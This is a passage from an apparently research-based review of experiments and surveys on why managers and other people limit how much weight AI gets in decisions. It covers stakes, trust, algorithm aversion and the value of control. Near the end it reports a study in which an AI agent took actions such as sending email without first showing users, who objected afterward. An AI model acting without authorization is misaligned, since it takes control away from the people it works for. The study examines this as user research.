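The findings may conflict partly because participants started with different levels of bias. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants began with a strong bias toward humans, so closer attention could reduce it considerably. In the German experiment, the students knew the exact odds and only 9 percent chose the expert to begin with, so the bias could hardly shrink. This is a guess, however, and it does not explain why the threat of a loss raised the German figure.

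Neither result settles what happens when a decision becomes more important. Bizer and colleagues kept the final amounts the same and changed only the students' starting point. A manager who moves from a small purchase to a large acquisition faces a larger sum and, usually, a more vivid possibility of loss. In practice, a company that tells its managers AI will help them avoid disasters cannot be sure which way they will react.

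### Experiments with managers have varied other things

Large experiments with managers are possible. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports one in which 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom each watched one of three videos, about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. The video about displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It gave them a reason to worry about AI in general, but did not change how much depended on any particular decision.

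Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, came closer to testing this in a survey of managers from 1,435 German firms. About 73 percent of respondents in an earlier round of the survey were chief executives or board members, so these are people who make such decisions. The managers imagined that their company needed extra long-term capacity for entry-level work. Half considered standardized work, such as maintaining data, while the other half considered work that required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers.

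Managers who read about complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone than managers who read about standardized work, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human review of the AI's output as more important, but only by 0.15 points. This difference is small partly because review already scored 4.32 out of 5 for standardized work, such as maintaining data, which left little room for a higher score. Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI rated review as slightly more important, so there is no sign here that experience with AI makes managers want to stop checking it.

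Complexity and stakes can overlap. Rost and Stephany expected mistakes in complex tasks to be harder to detect and to have worse consequences. But even the complex tasks were entry-level work, so the experiment doesn't show how the same managers would feel about a simple decision that could ruin the firm.

Across four studies on communication, *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) found that leaders were more reluctant to let an AI assistant talk to employees on their behalf about sensitive issues than about operational ones. A sensitive conversation can have high stakes for the employee, but the researchers chose these issues because they increase the leader's need to show care and keep control. A costly operational problem might have high stakes without increasing either need.

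### Why risk and ambiguity need separate tests

Executives who already use AI seem to distinguish between these two sources of difficulty. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a research center at MIT's business school, sorts decisions into a matrix by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how much the data leave the answer open. Risk is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be, including how hard they would be to reverse. The matrix draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that was using more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

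| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, while a person watches for patterns. Example: selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Consequential: let AI act within strict limits, while people monitor it and handle exceptions. Example: upgrading a customer's plan |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: people and AI experiment together. Example: generating ideas for a campaign | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them. Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network |

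According to the matrix, high risk alone is not a reason to have people make every decision. One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that rule to work out which customer-service decisions an AI agent could make and which needed a person. They introduced the agents to small groups of customers first, then extended them. MIT CISR argues that a human response to every question would have slowed the service without necessarily improving it. People still make network decisions because these involve trade-offs among reliability, cost and customers' experience that the data cannot settle.

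The matrix also shows which comparisons researchers have left out. The German students who chose between a consultant and a program read in both versions that the decision was very complicated, so the experiment compared exploratory decisions with strategic ones. Rost and Stephany moved managers from routine work toward exploratory work. Neither study compared routine decisions with consequential ones, where the answer is clear but a mistake would have serious consequences. Managers might be quite willing to let AI make those decisions, and the general claim that people want more control when stakes are high would then be wrong for a large share of company decisions.

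The matrix is weak evidence of what managers prefer. It is advice based mostly on conversations with technology, data and governance executives at companies that are actively introducing AI, and the briefing does not compare results between companies that follow it and companies that don't. It does show that some executives accept AI-made decisions with serious consequences if the decision is well defined and someone sets the limits.

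### When preferring the human makes sense

Students who chose the human adviser accepted a lower chance of success. Filiz and colleagues call this behavior the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because it is most common where it does the most damage. Whether a manager who does the same is making a mistake depends on the consequences of failure.

Suppose a success is worth 10 to the company and a failure costs 10, whoever decides. The human succeeds 60 percent of the time, for an average result of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, for an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it is clearly better.

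Now suppose an AI failure causes a loss of L, while a human failure still causes a loss of 10. The AI's average result is then 7 − 0.3 × L, which is higher than the human's 2 as long as L is less than about 16.7. The manager should therefore prefer the human only if the loss from an AI failure is at least two-thirds larger than the loss from a human failure.

Higher stakes alone do not change this. If every amount is a thousand times larger, the limit is about 16,700 against a human failure cost of 10,000, and the ratio is still 1.67. Caution does not favor the human either. If failure would bankrupt the company either way, choosing the human raises the probability of bankruptcy from 30 to 40 percent, which should worry a cautious manager more than a bold one. The consultant experiment described the same consequences whichever adviser the student chose, so the program was the better choice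 in both versions.

The limit tightens somewhat when the cost of failure grows and the value of success does not. If success is still worth 10 but a human failure costs 1,000, the AI is better only while its own failures cost less than about 1,337, or 1.34 times as much. Both options lose money on average in this case, so it applies to decisions that the company can't avoid. However large the losses get, the ratio never falls below about 1.33, which is the human's failure rate (40%) divided by the AI's (30%).

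An AI's failure could plausibly cost much more than a human's. A manager who misjudges a contract harms one deal, but the same flaw in an AI system could affect every contract until someone notices. Customers or courts might also react more harshly to a machine's error, depending on whom people blame for failures. A manager who prefers the human for these reasons is making a claim about costs that the company can check.

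Managers may also doubt that the AI's 70 percent success rate applies to high-stakes decisions. An AI system usually builds its record on common decisions, while the decisions that could ruin a company are rare and often unlike earlier ones. If AI and human failures cause equal losses, the human becomes the better choice once the AI's success rate on these unusual decisions falls below 60 percent. If an AI failure causes a loss of 15 and a human failure a loss of 10, that threshold rises to 68 percent, only 2 points below the AI's usual rate. The students in the experiments had no such reason for doubt, because the researchers told them the success rates for the decision in front of them, but real managers almost never have figures that good.

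Higher stakes make a stronger case for having a person check the AI than for replacing it. Suppose that 30% of the AI's decisions are bad, and that a manager who reviews every decision stops a quarter of the bad ones and lets all the good ones through. Each review takes working time worth 1 unit. If each failure loses 10 units, the review prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.75 units per decision, which is less than the time is worth. If each failure loses 100 units, the review prevents an average loss of 7.5, which is much more than the time is worth. A manager who wants to approve large investments but not small purchases may be making this calculation. The benefit shrinks if the manager also blocks good decisions, and it disappears if the manager fails to spot the bad ones.

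### People can defer to AI more when stakes rise

Higher stakes should at least make reviewers more careful. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with 52 people recruited online, who diagnosed a made-up bone disease from computer-generated X-rays of imaginary creatures. They first judged 40 images alone and then judged the same images with advice from an AI, which was right about 28 and wrong about 12. For some participants the disease was mild, and they could earn a bonus of £1.50. For the rest it was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50, and they needed higher accuracy to keep it. (Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.)

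Participants with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis when they had the AI's advice but were no more accurate, and they made more errors on the images the AI got wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the low-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer, but this pattern was weaker or absent when the stakes were higher. Johnson suggests that the images may have left people unsure of their own judgment, and that under pressure they shifted some of the responsibility to the AI.

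The experiment was small and its participants were not experts. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how important the diagnosis was, so it is unclear how strongly they felt the difference in stakes. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to infer behavior from stated preferences. Someone can ask for human control over a serious decision beforehand and then follow the AI when the case is hard and its recommendation is confident. Both groups had the same median trust score, 3.38, so Johnson's participants did not need to trust the AI more to follow it.

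## Whether distrust of AI explains the preference

The simplest reason for managers to keep the larger share of a decision is that they believe the AI would decide worse. According to the trust explanation, a manager's view of the AI's competence affects how willing they are to rely on it, and that willingness determines how much weight the AI gets.

A little distrust of AI is enough to produce a 70/30 split. Suppose a manager and an AI both predict how well an applicant will do the job. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average gives the AI a weight of m² ÷ (m² + a²), where m is the manager's typical error and a is the AI's. If the manager is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 15, the AI's best weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 225), or 31 percent. The split in the 2021 research would therefore suit managers who think the AI's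 errors are about one and a half times as large as their own.

The formula is worse at explaining why some managers want full human control. Even if the AI is typically off by 40 points, its best weight is still 6 percent. A manager who gives it no weight must think that it mostly repeats the manager's own mistakes, or care about something besides accuracy.

### How closely trust and AI weight go together

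*Trust and AI weight* tested the chain from trust to weight in its surveys on hiring and performance reviews. The chain comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone's Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust (2010), which divides trust into an attitude toward another agent, a decision to rely on it and the act of relying. Three questions about trust in AI measured the attitude, three about plans to collaborate with AI measured the decision, and the weight on the slider represented the act.

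People who trusted AI more gave it more weight, with a correlation of 0.55 in the hiring survey and 0.56 in the performance survey. Differences in trust statistically account for about 30 percent of the variation in AI weight. The table shows the average weight these correlations predict at each level of trust, on the surveys' scale from 1 to 6.

| Trust in AI | Predicted AI weight, hiring | Predicted AI weight, performance reviews |
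|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 32% |
| 4 | 41% | 45% |
| 5 | 52% | 58% |
| 6 | 64% | 71% |

These figures fit the trust explanation quite well. People with a trust score of 5 would, on average, give AI slightly more than half the weight, so in these surveys the preference for a human majority disappears at high trust. Even at the highest score, people would keep about a third of the decision. This estimate is less certain than the others because a score of 6 was about two standard deviations or more above the average, so few people can have given it. Keeping a third is compatible with trusting AI, since averaging in a less accurate judgment can still improve the result.

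In the hiring survey, respondents whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher gave AI a weight 0.56 standard deviations higher on average. Willingness to collaborate with AI accounted for 0.21 of that difference, and the remaining 0.35 was a direct link between trust and weight.

The performance survey added a question about free will, meaning an AI's ability to set its own goals, change its intentions and choose how to act. The researchers expected people to find such an AI threatening, and so to be less willing to work with it even if they trusted it. The results matched this expectation, but the effect was small. Each extra point of trust went with about 12.6 points more AI weight among people who saw little free will in AI, compared with about 11.1 points among those who saw a lot.

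Another result in the same survey is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a willful machine. People who saw more free will in AI gave it more weight, with a correlation of 0.54, nearly as strong as the correlation for trust. The correlation is still about 0.39 after adjusting for trust. Perhaps people who think AI can make its own decisions also think it can make good ones. One of the five statements on the free-will scale was "AI has the ability to make decisions". Participants rated these statements after setting the slider.

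### Why a single survey cannot show that trust comes first

Participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so the correlations cannot show whether trust determined the weight. Someone who likes the idea of working with AI might report trusting it for that reason. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory allows for this, because it holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit their decisions.

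The statistics are not evidence that trust comes before willingness, because reversing the order gives a similar result. Based on the reported correlations for the hiring survey, without the paper's other adjustments, the path from trust through willingness to weight is 0.26, and the path from willingness through trust to weight is 0.20.

A third factor could also raise both trust and the weight given to AI. Adjusting for familiarity with AI lowers the correlations only to about 0.48 and 0.51. General enthusiasm for technology could explain more, but the surveys did not measure it. Some people may also choose high numbers on any scale, and the trust questions come close to asking about weight.

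Participants in these surveys rated their trust in AI, at 4.1 and 4.3 out of 6 on average, but not their trust in their own judgment. Both ratings matter because distrust of AI bears on decision weights only relative to a manager's trust in herself. A manager who trusts AI at 4 has reason to keep the larger share of a decision if she trusts herself at 5, but not if she trusts herself at 4 as well.

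### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

Experiments can avoid the problem of order by controlling what people see before they choose. In their 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues showed some participants an algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, before all participants chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it over a less accurate human, even when they had seen it outperform the human. What people learn about an algorithm's performance can therefore change how much they rely on it, as the trust explanation requires. But these participants reacted to the errors far more strongly than the algorithm's track record justified.

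In 2020, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people are less willing to use the best available algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict. Their explanation is that people seem to care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one, so they like methods with some chance of being almost exactly right. This explanation does not require people to be mistaken about the algorithm's accuracy.

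Suppose an algorithm is always off by 10 points, while a human expert is exactly right half the time and off by 24 points the other half. The algorithm's average error is 10 and the expert's is 12. If a manager's displeasure equals the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 3.2 units of displeasure every time and the expert causes 2.4 on average. The manager therefore prefers the expert while knowing that the algorithm is more accurate. If the company responds with more evidence of the algorithm's accuracy, it will not address the reason for this preference.

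### Business forecasts from a person and from AI

Some of the reluctance in such experiments may have little to do with algorithms. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, point out that participants in the standard design first work out their own forecast and then have to give it up. People become attached to what they produce. They also know how they reached their own forecast, while the algorithm's comes without an explanation. They might be just as reluctant to replace their forecast with a stranger's.

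Kotzian and colleagues therefore gave participants two finished forecasts. The 138 participants averaged 27 years of work experience, mostly outside management accounting, and were not necessarily managers. Each played a division's head of finance, who had to report expected sales growth to top management, and earned more money for a more accurate report. Management accountant A, who regularly did this job, predicted 4.2 percent. The second forecast, of 5.9 percent, came from either an AI or another management accountant, B. In the past, this second source had been either as accurate as A or clearly more accurate.

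Participants could report any figure they liked, and its position between 4.2 and 5.9 percent reveals how much weight they gave the second source.

| Second source | Its past record | Average growth reported | Implied weight on second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | As good as A's | 4.66% | 27% |
| Accountant B | As good as A's | 4.70% | 29% |
| AI | Better than A's | 4.71% | 30% |
| Accountant B | Better than A's | 4.88% | 40% |

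The AI received almost exactly the share that managers accepted in the 2021 research, but so did accountant B when B's record matched A's. This suggests that participants mainly favored the person who normally made the forecast.

They also gave the better source too little weight, whoever it was. Its past errors added up to 7.3 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for accountant A. If those totals fairly reflect typical errors, the weighting formula gives the better source 84 percent of the weight.

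The experiment was too small to rule out a real aversion to AI. With the two levels of accuracy pooled, participants gave the AI about 7 points less weight than accountant B, but sampling error means the difference could be anywhere from 13 points more to 27 points less. Participants also kept the final say, so the experiment did not test whether they would have let either source decide.

Afterward, participants rated how trustworthy they found each source, in general and in how it had gathered and interpreted its data. None of these ratings predicted which forecast people relied on, once the researchers had accounted for beliefs about each source's past performance. Those beliefs did predict reliance. For each extra point by which people rated the second source's record above A's, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the second source about 14 percentage points more weight. The experiment suggests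 that a general feeling of trust adds little to a belief about the track record. Kotzian and colleagues conclude that trust is largely irrelevant, which goes too far if trust includes the expectation that a source will perform well.

The researchers also argue that people overlook an algorithm's good performance. A better record raised participants' ratings of accountant B by 0.46 points and their ratings of the AI by only 0.21. This is weak evidence, because calculations from the reported figures suggest that chance alone would produce a gap this large more than half the time.

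The second experiment weakens their further claim that people act on what they believe about human forecasters but not about algorithms. In the first experiment, each extra point of perceived performance went with about 21 more points of weight for accountant B and 8 for the AI. If the claim were right, the second experiment, with 204 new participants, should have shown this gap again, but the increase was about 10 points for each.

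The second experiment also tested whether people would give the second forecast more weight if it came with an explanation of how it was made. They gave an explained forecast about 14 points more weight, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and the increase was about as large for accountant B as for the AI. This offers little support for the idea that companies can win managers over by explaining their AI systems, although a different kind of explanation might work better.

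### Beliefs that change slowly, and managers who move apart

Studying how trust develops requires observing people over repeated choices. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept the AI's output or act independently. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks, and participants repeatedly reported how accurate they thought it was.

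People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. They reported their beliefs before making each choice, so this is better evidence than a single survey that the beliefs came first. It doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the choices, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs. The paper gives two accounts of how people's confidence in their own ability affected delegation. According to the abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less even when their beliefs about its accuracy were the same, but the introduction reports no such effect.

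Beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose a manager believes an AI is right half the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get 5 out of 10 cases right. She then watches it get 9 out of another 10 right. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. If she moved only half as far, she would arrive at 60 percent.

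Slow updating makes the trust explanation harder to test. Managers who still give an AI 30 percent of the weight a month after their company shows them it is accurate may distrust it less than before, but still more than the evidence justifies. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, so that people who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Managers may therefore expect too much of AI in an investment decision after seeing it write good emails, or too little after seeing it make mistakes in a spreadsheet.

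Researchers found a related pattern when they followed 875 store managers over time. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a person's unseen state, in this case willingness to delegate, from a series of observed choices. Managers who recognized what the AI could do were willing to delegate and appeared to work with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. Their ongoing judgments of the AI's performance changed their willingness to delegate, which in turn affected how they judged the AI.

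This feedback could sustain a manager's distrust even if the AI is good. A manager who rarely delegates to the AI sees few cases in which it succeeds, so they may never get much evidence against an early bad impression. Averages could also hide the effects of this feedback. If half the managers raise the AI's share from 30 to 50 percent and the other half cut it from 30 to 10 percent, the average stays at 30 percent even though every manager has changed the AI's share.

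The store managers who were more willing to delegate tended to perform better. Delegation may have helped them, or stronger managers might be quicker to recognize a useful tool.

### Managers who trust AI more than themselves

Distrust of AI would be harder to defend as an explanation if many managers already thought AI had better judgment than they did. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that about a third of them do. The figure comes from an August 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. It covered 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees.

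| | Respondents | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Employees without a managerial role | 2,952 | 16.3% |

The difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but both groups are about twice as likely as other employees to put AI's judgment above their own. If distrust explained the preference for human-dominant collaboration, managers should be more willing than their staff to let AI lead, and about a third of managers should want AI to have most of the weight in decisions. In the 2021 research, only about 5 percent of managers wanted this.

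That comparison overstates the conflict. The two surveys were five years apart, and Charter left out people who do not use AI, who probably trust it less. Newer figures on decision weights come closer to Charter's one-third. If the answers in *Trust and AI weight* followed a bell curve, about 30 percent of participants gave AI more than half the weight in hiring and 47 percent did in performance reviews. The real shares are probably lower, because many participants likely set the slider to exactly 50. About two-thirds of the managers in Charter's survey do not trust AI more than they trust themselves, and distrust may still explain their preference.

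It is also unclear what people mean by trusting AI "more than their own judgment." Someone may be thinking of looking up facts or checking a calculation and would answer differently about dismissing an employee. Peck notes that the survey did not record whether executives follow AI's advice in consequential decisions. Brian Elliott, a co-author of Charter's report, suggests that AI's summaries and high-level answers suit much of what leaders need, whereas other employees deal with specifics, where AI's gaps are easier to see. If he is right, managers may trust AI more than other employees do because they ask it easier questions.

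Executives seem to keep checking AI even when they trust it. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports from the same survey that 81 percent of executives always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71 percent of workers. Since 32.8 percent of executives trust AI more than their own judgment, at least 13.8 percent must be in both groups (32.8 + 81 − 100). So at least two in five of the executives who trust AI more than themselves say they usually check its work. A manager may think AI is right more often than she is and still expect to catch some of its mistakes.

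Executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI output they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. That is plausible, but the survey figures do not establish it. Whatever the reason, the finding weakens the trust explanation's link between trust and reliance, because people who use output they doubt are relying on AI without trusting it.

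### Trusting AI without wanting it to lead

Charter's survey compared trust in AI with trust in oneself but did not cover who should be in charge. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed the American public about both trust in AI and who should lead. The wish for AI to take a leading role in a human-AI team averaged 2.65 on a five-point scale, below the 3.02 for trust in an AI agent. The scales measure different things, so the gap between the averages does not mean much by itself. It is more informative to look at how each answer related to the amount of work people wanted AI to do.

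Each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more on the scale for how much of a task AI should do. Among people with equal trust, each extra point of desired AI leadership went with another 0.20 points. If reluctance to let AI lead were only distrust, answers about leadership should predict little more about delegation once trust is accounted for. They might still predict something, because a single question measures trust imperfectly and the leadership question could capture some of the trust it missed.

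The results for separate areas of life show more directly that people can trust AI and still want to stay involved. Trust in AI was highest for learning (3.33) and travel (3.32). Yet people thought learning required a lot of collaboration with AI (about 3.37), as much as medicine and physical health did. Learning may be a special case, since a person who hands the whole task to AI learns nothing. Mental health fits the distrust explanation better, because it had the lowest trust in AI (2.49), the highest perceived need for collaboration (3.54) and the least wish for AI to do the work.

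About a quarter of the codable written answers wanted AI both to help and to carry out the task or produce the result itself. One person, asked about adjusting daily routines in response to health information, wanted AI to act "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". Someone who distrusted the AI's competence would have little reason to let it act autonomously.

At work, people wanted AI to do the entire task in only 11 percent of cases. The workplace tasks ranged from reviewing job applicants to organizing receipts, so this figure is weak evidence about any particular decision. Most respondents (62 percent) reported a positive or very positive attitude toward AI.

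Respondents who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted AI to do less, even when they trusted it as much as others did. Per point on the scale, this worry mattered about a sixth as much as trust. Making AI more accurate would not remove the worry, and might make it worse by leaving people with fewer reasons to do the task themselves.

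## Whether the wish for control explains the preference

A manager may refuse to hand a decision to an AI system even if she thinks it decides better than she does. She may expect to catch some of its mistakes, like making decisions enough to accept somewhat worse results, or fear that she will lose standing, and eventually her job, if she stops making them.

These motives predict different behavior. A manager who wants control to correct errors should give it up once she learns that her corrections don't improve the results. Her motive is close to distrust, because it depends on how good she thinks she and the AI are. A manager who values deciding for its own sake should keep some decisions even when she knows that another person or a machine would make them better. A manager who is protecting his position should care about who appears to be in charge. He might let AI do most of the work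 as long as his colleagues still see him decide, and a guarantee that his job is safe should make him more willing to share control.

These managers might all give the AI 30 percent of the weight in a decision, so asking about decision weights cannot distinguish between them. Experiments can distinguish between them by changing who would take over the decision, what people must give up to keep it, or how much control they have.

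### People are reluctant to delegate to humans too

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tested whether people resist AI in particular or resist delegating decisions to anyone. They ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring, which is a decision about other people, and one on forecasting, which is mainly analytical. The experiments also differed in how many decisions participants faced. Each participant stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent.

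Participants delegated too little to both the human and the AI agent, even when told that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

Participants were no happier to delegate to the human than to the AI, which suggests that distrust of AI was not the main obstacle. This comparison is weaker evidence that people value control for its own sake, because distrust alone could produce the same result. Suppose someone keeps 40 decisions that she should hand over to the AI and 50 that she should hand over to the human. The wish to decide could account for 30 decisions in each case, and distrust for the other 10 and 20. But distrust could also account for all 40 and all 50. The stronger evidence for a control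 motive is that participants held back from delegating to both agents after learning that both were better than they were.

Even then, they may not have believed that the agents were better than them. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes research by Dargnies and coauthors in which people acting as managers often didn't delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruiting skill. Many thought they were good at the job, though to an observer they would have seemed to want control. They delegated more after feedback about their own errors, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics didn't make them more willing to accept it.

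Feedback doesn't seem to remove all of the reluctance, however. According to Irlenbusch, *Measuring preferences for algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) found that information about performance increased reliance on AI but rarely eliminated the desire for personal control.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) also found, in two experiments with 5,639 participants, that people would rather delegate moral decisions to a machine than to a person. This result suggests that the gap between the two agents may arise because people choose the AI when it lets them shift responsibility. In that case, greater willingness to delegate to AI would not show greater trust in it.

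Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what delegation involves for managers, who usually know the people they delegate to, can question them, and can take the work back if it goes badly. A participant who refuses to delegate to a human agent may do so because the agent is a stranger, whereas a manager might well prefer a trusted deputy to an AI. The order of preference that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found could therefore reverse inside a company. Participants' careers also don't depend on being seen to decide, so the experiments cannot measure how much this affects managers.

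### What people give up to keep a decision

Economists call the authority to make a choice a decision right. They can measure its value by how much people will sacrifice to keep it. But people usually keep a decision partly because they expect a better result, so economists have to subtract the value of that expected improvement to find how much people value control itself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, solved this with a two-part experiment. In the first part, participants could make a choice themselves or leave it to another person, whose effort determined the chance of success. Each participant named the lowest effort at which they would delegate. At that level, deciding and delegating should be equally attractive. In the second part, the same participants put a cash value on two lotteries, one with the odds and prizes they would have faced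 by deciding and the other with those they would have faced by delegating. The lotteries involved no decision, so any difference between the two values shows how much the participant valued the decision right itself.

Suppose a participant has a 50 percent chance of winning €100 if she decides, and will delegate only if the other person offers her at least a 60 percent chance. If she values plain lotteries with those odds at €50 and €60, she is giving up €10 to keep the decision. The method works whatever a person's attitude to risk, because it compares her own valuations. It also leaves little room for overconfidence, since participants know the odds.

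Most participants put a positive price on the right to decide. When researchers repeated and refined the experiment in France and Japan, this value did not seem to come from a wish to affect another person or to avoid being affected by one. If people mainly wanted power over others, they might mind delegating to an AI less than delegating to a human, because nobody gains power when a machine decides. The French and Japanese results suggest that people would also pay to keep a decision from an AI, though the experiment did not include one.

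People differ in how much they want control, as they do in how much weight they would give AI. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp also measured how much people value choosing apart from any practical benefit. Most participants liked having the choice, but a substantial minority would rather not have had it. A manager in that minority might be glad to let AI decide even if it decided no better than she would.

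If people will pay more for control when more is at stake, the wish for control could help explain why they want to keep high-risk decisions. Bartling and colleagues varied the payoffs and found that participants placed a higher monetary value on the right to decide when the payoffs were larger, but that higher value is not enough by itself to make people delegate less.

A manager who would give up 5 percent of a decision's value to make it herself would pay €5,000 to control a €100,000 decision. If the AI would improve the result by 8 percent, or €8,000, she delegates. On a €10 million decision, both amounts are a hundred times larger, €500,000 and €800,000, so she still delegates.

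The wish for control would lead her to keep the larger decision only if the amount she would give up for control rises faster than the stakes. If she would give up 10 percent of the larger decision's value, or €1 million, the AI's €800,000 would no longer be enough to make her delegate. If she would give up €5,000 regardless of the stakes, she should become more willing to delegate as they grow, because control would cost her more and be worth no more to her. The finding by Bartling and colleagues is evidence against a fixed amount, but it doesn't establish that the amount rises faster than the stakes, especially at the scale of an acquisition, since their participants played for small sums in a laboratory.

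### A little control can be enough

If people value control, giving them some should make them more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of three studies, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardized math test. They could use a statistical model, and they knew that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate final estimates earned a larger bonus, up to $5.

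The researchers randomly gave participants different amounts of control over the model:

- Some had to choose between using only the model's estimates and using only their own.
- Some could adjust each of the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model.
- Some could overrule 10 of its 20 estimates by any amount if they chose the model.
- The rest saw every estimate and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

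People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its estimates, even within these limits, and they made better forecasts as a result. They may still have wanted to modify the estimates in order to correct errors. With the 10-percentile limit, someone who moved every estimate in the right direction could have cut the average error from 17.5 to as little as 7.5, doubling the bonus from $2 to $4. Nobody could expect to do that well, but being able to adjust the estimates had some value.

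In the second study, the researchers varied how far participants could adjust the model's estimates, and this made little difference to how many chose the model. That makes error correction a less convincing explanation, because people who wanted to fix the model's mistakes should have preferred more room to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but did not particularly want more of it.

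For the managers in the 2021 research, by contrast, the amount of control mattered up to a human weight of about 70 percent. The two results are compatible if having any say matters most when the alternative is having none. Participants in the modification experiment chose whether to use the model at all, while the managers rated splits in which people nearly always had some weight. Those participants were also 22 years old on average and were guessing test scores, which few of them probably saw as their own responsibility.

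Control also improved people's opinion of the model. In the third study, compared with participants who could not adjust the model's forecasts, those who could thought it performed better, were more satisfied with the process, and were more likely to choose an algorithm again. Trust and control are therefore harder to separate than the two explanations imply. If a company lets its managers make small adjustments to an AI's scores, they may come to trust it more, and anyone who surveyed them then would attribute their acceptance of the AI to trust rather than control.

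The effect is not specific to algorithms, since people in an additional study were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant when they could modify them. Dietvorst and colleagues think this happened because people expected both the algorithm and the earlier participant to make mistakes.

Later experiments mostly confirm that being able to intervene makes people more willing to use algorithms, though the effect can be modest. Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. People chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and that share was 7 percentage points higher when they could monitor and adjust the recommendation. A general wish for control should have made both advisers more attractive, so the shift toward the algorithm suggests that being able to intervene also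 eased a worry about algorithms in particular. In an experiment on setting prices, participants handed the task to a self-learning algorithm significantly more often when they could override it.

Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and being able to adjust the recommendations made their decisions worse overall. People who wanted control only to correct errors would have little reason to want this ability, unless they didn't realize how badly they were using it.

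### Control over what the AI does

In these experiments, the AI produced a number. An AI agent can also act, for example by sending a message, which gives people something else to control. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, send email and run commands on a computer. After each task, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

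Students wanted this most when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor (average 4.65), and their trust was also lowest for that task (3.10). The researchers had classed the stakes of the email as only moderate. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't produce the same response. For that task, the agent only reported what it had found, and students could check its answer, whereas nobody can take back an email that a professor has received.

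Students also regretted actions that the agent had taken without showing them first, even when they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". A wish to correct errors does not easily explain this regret, because the students saw no errors. They objected to the agent doing something they had not authorized.

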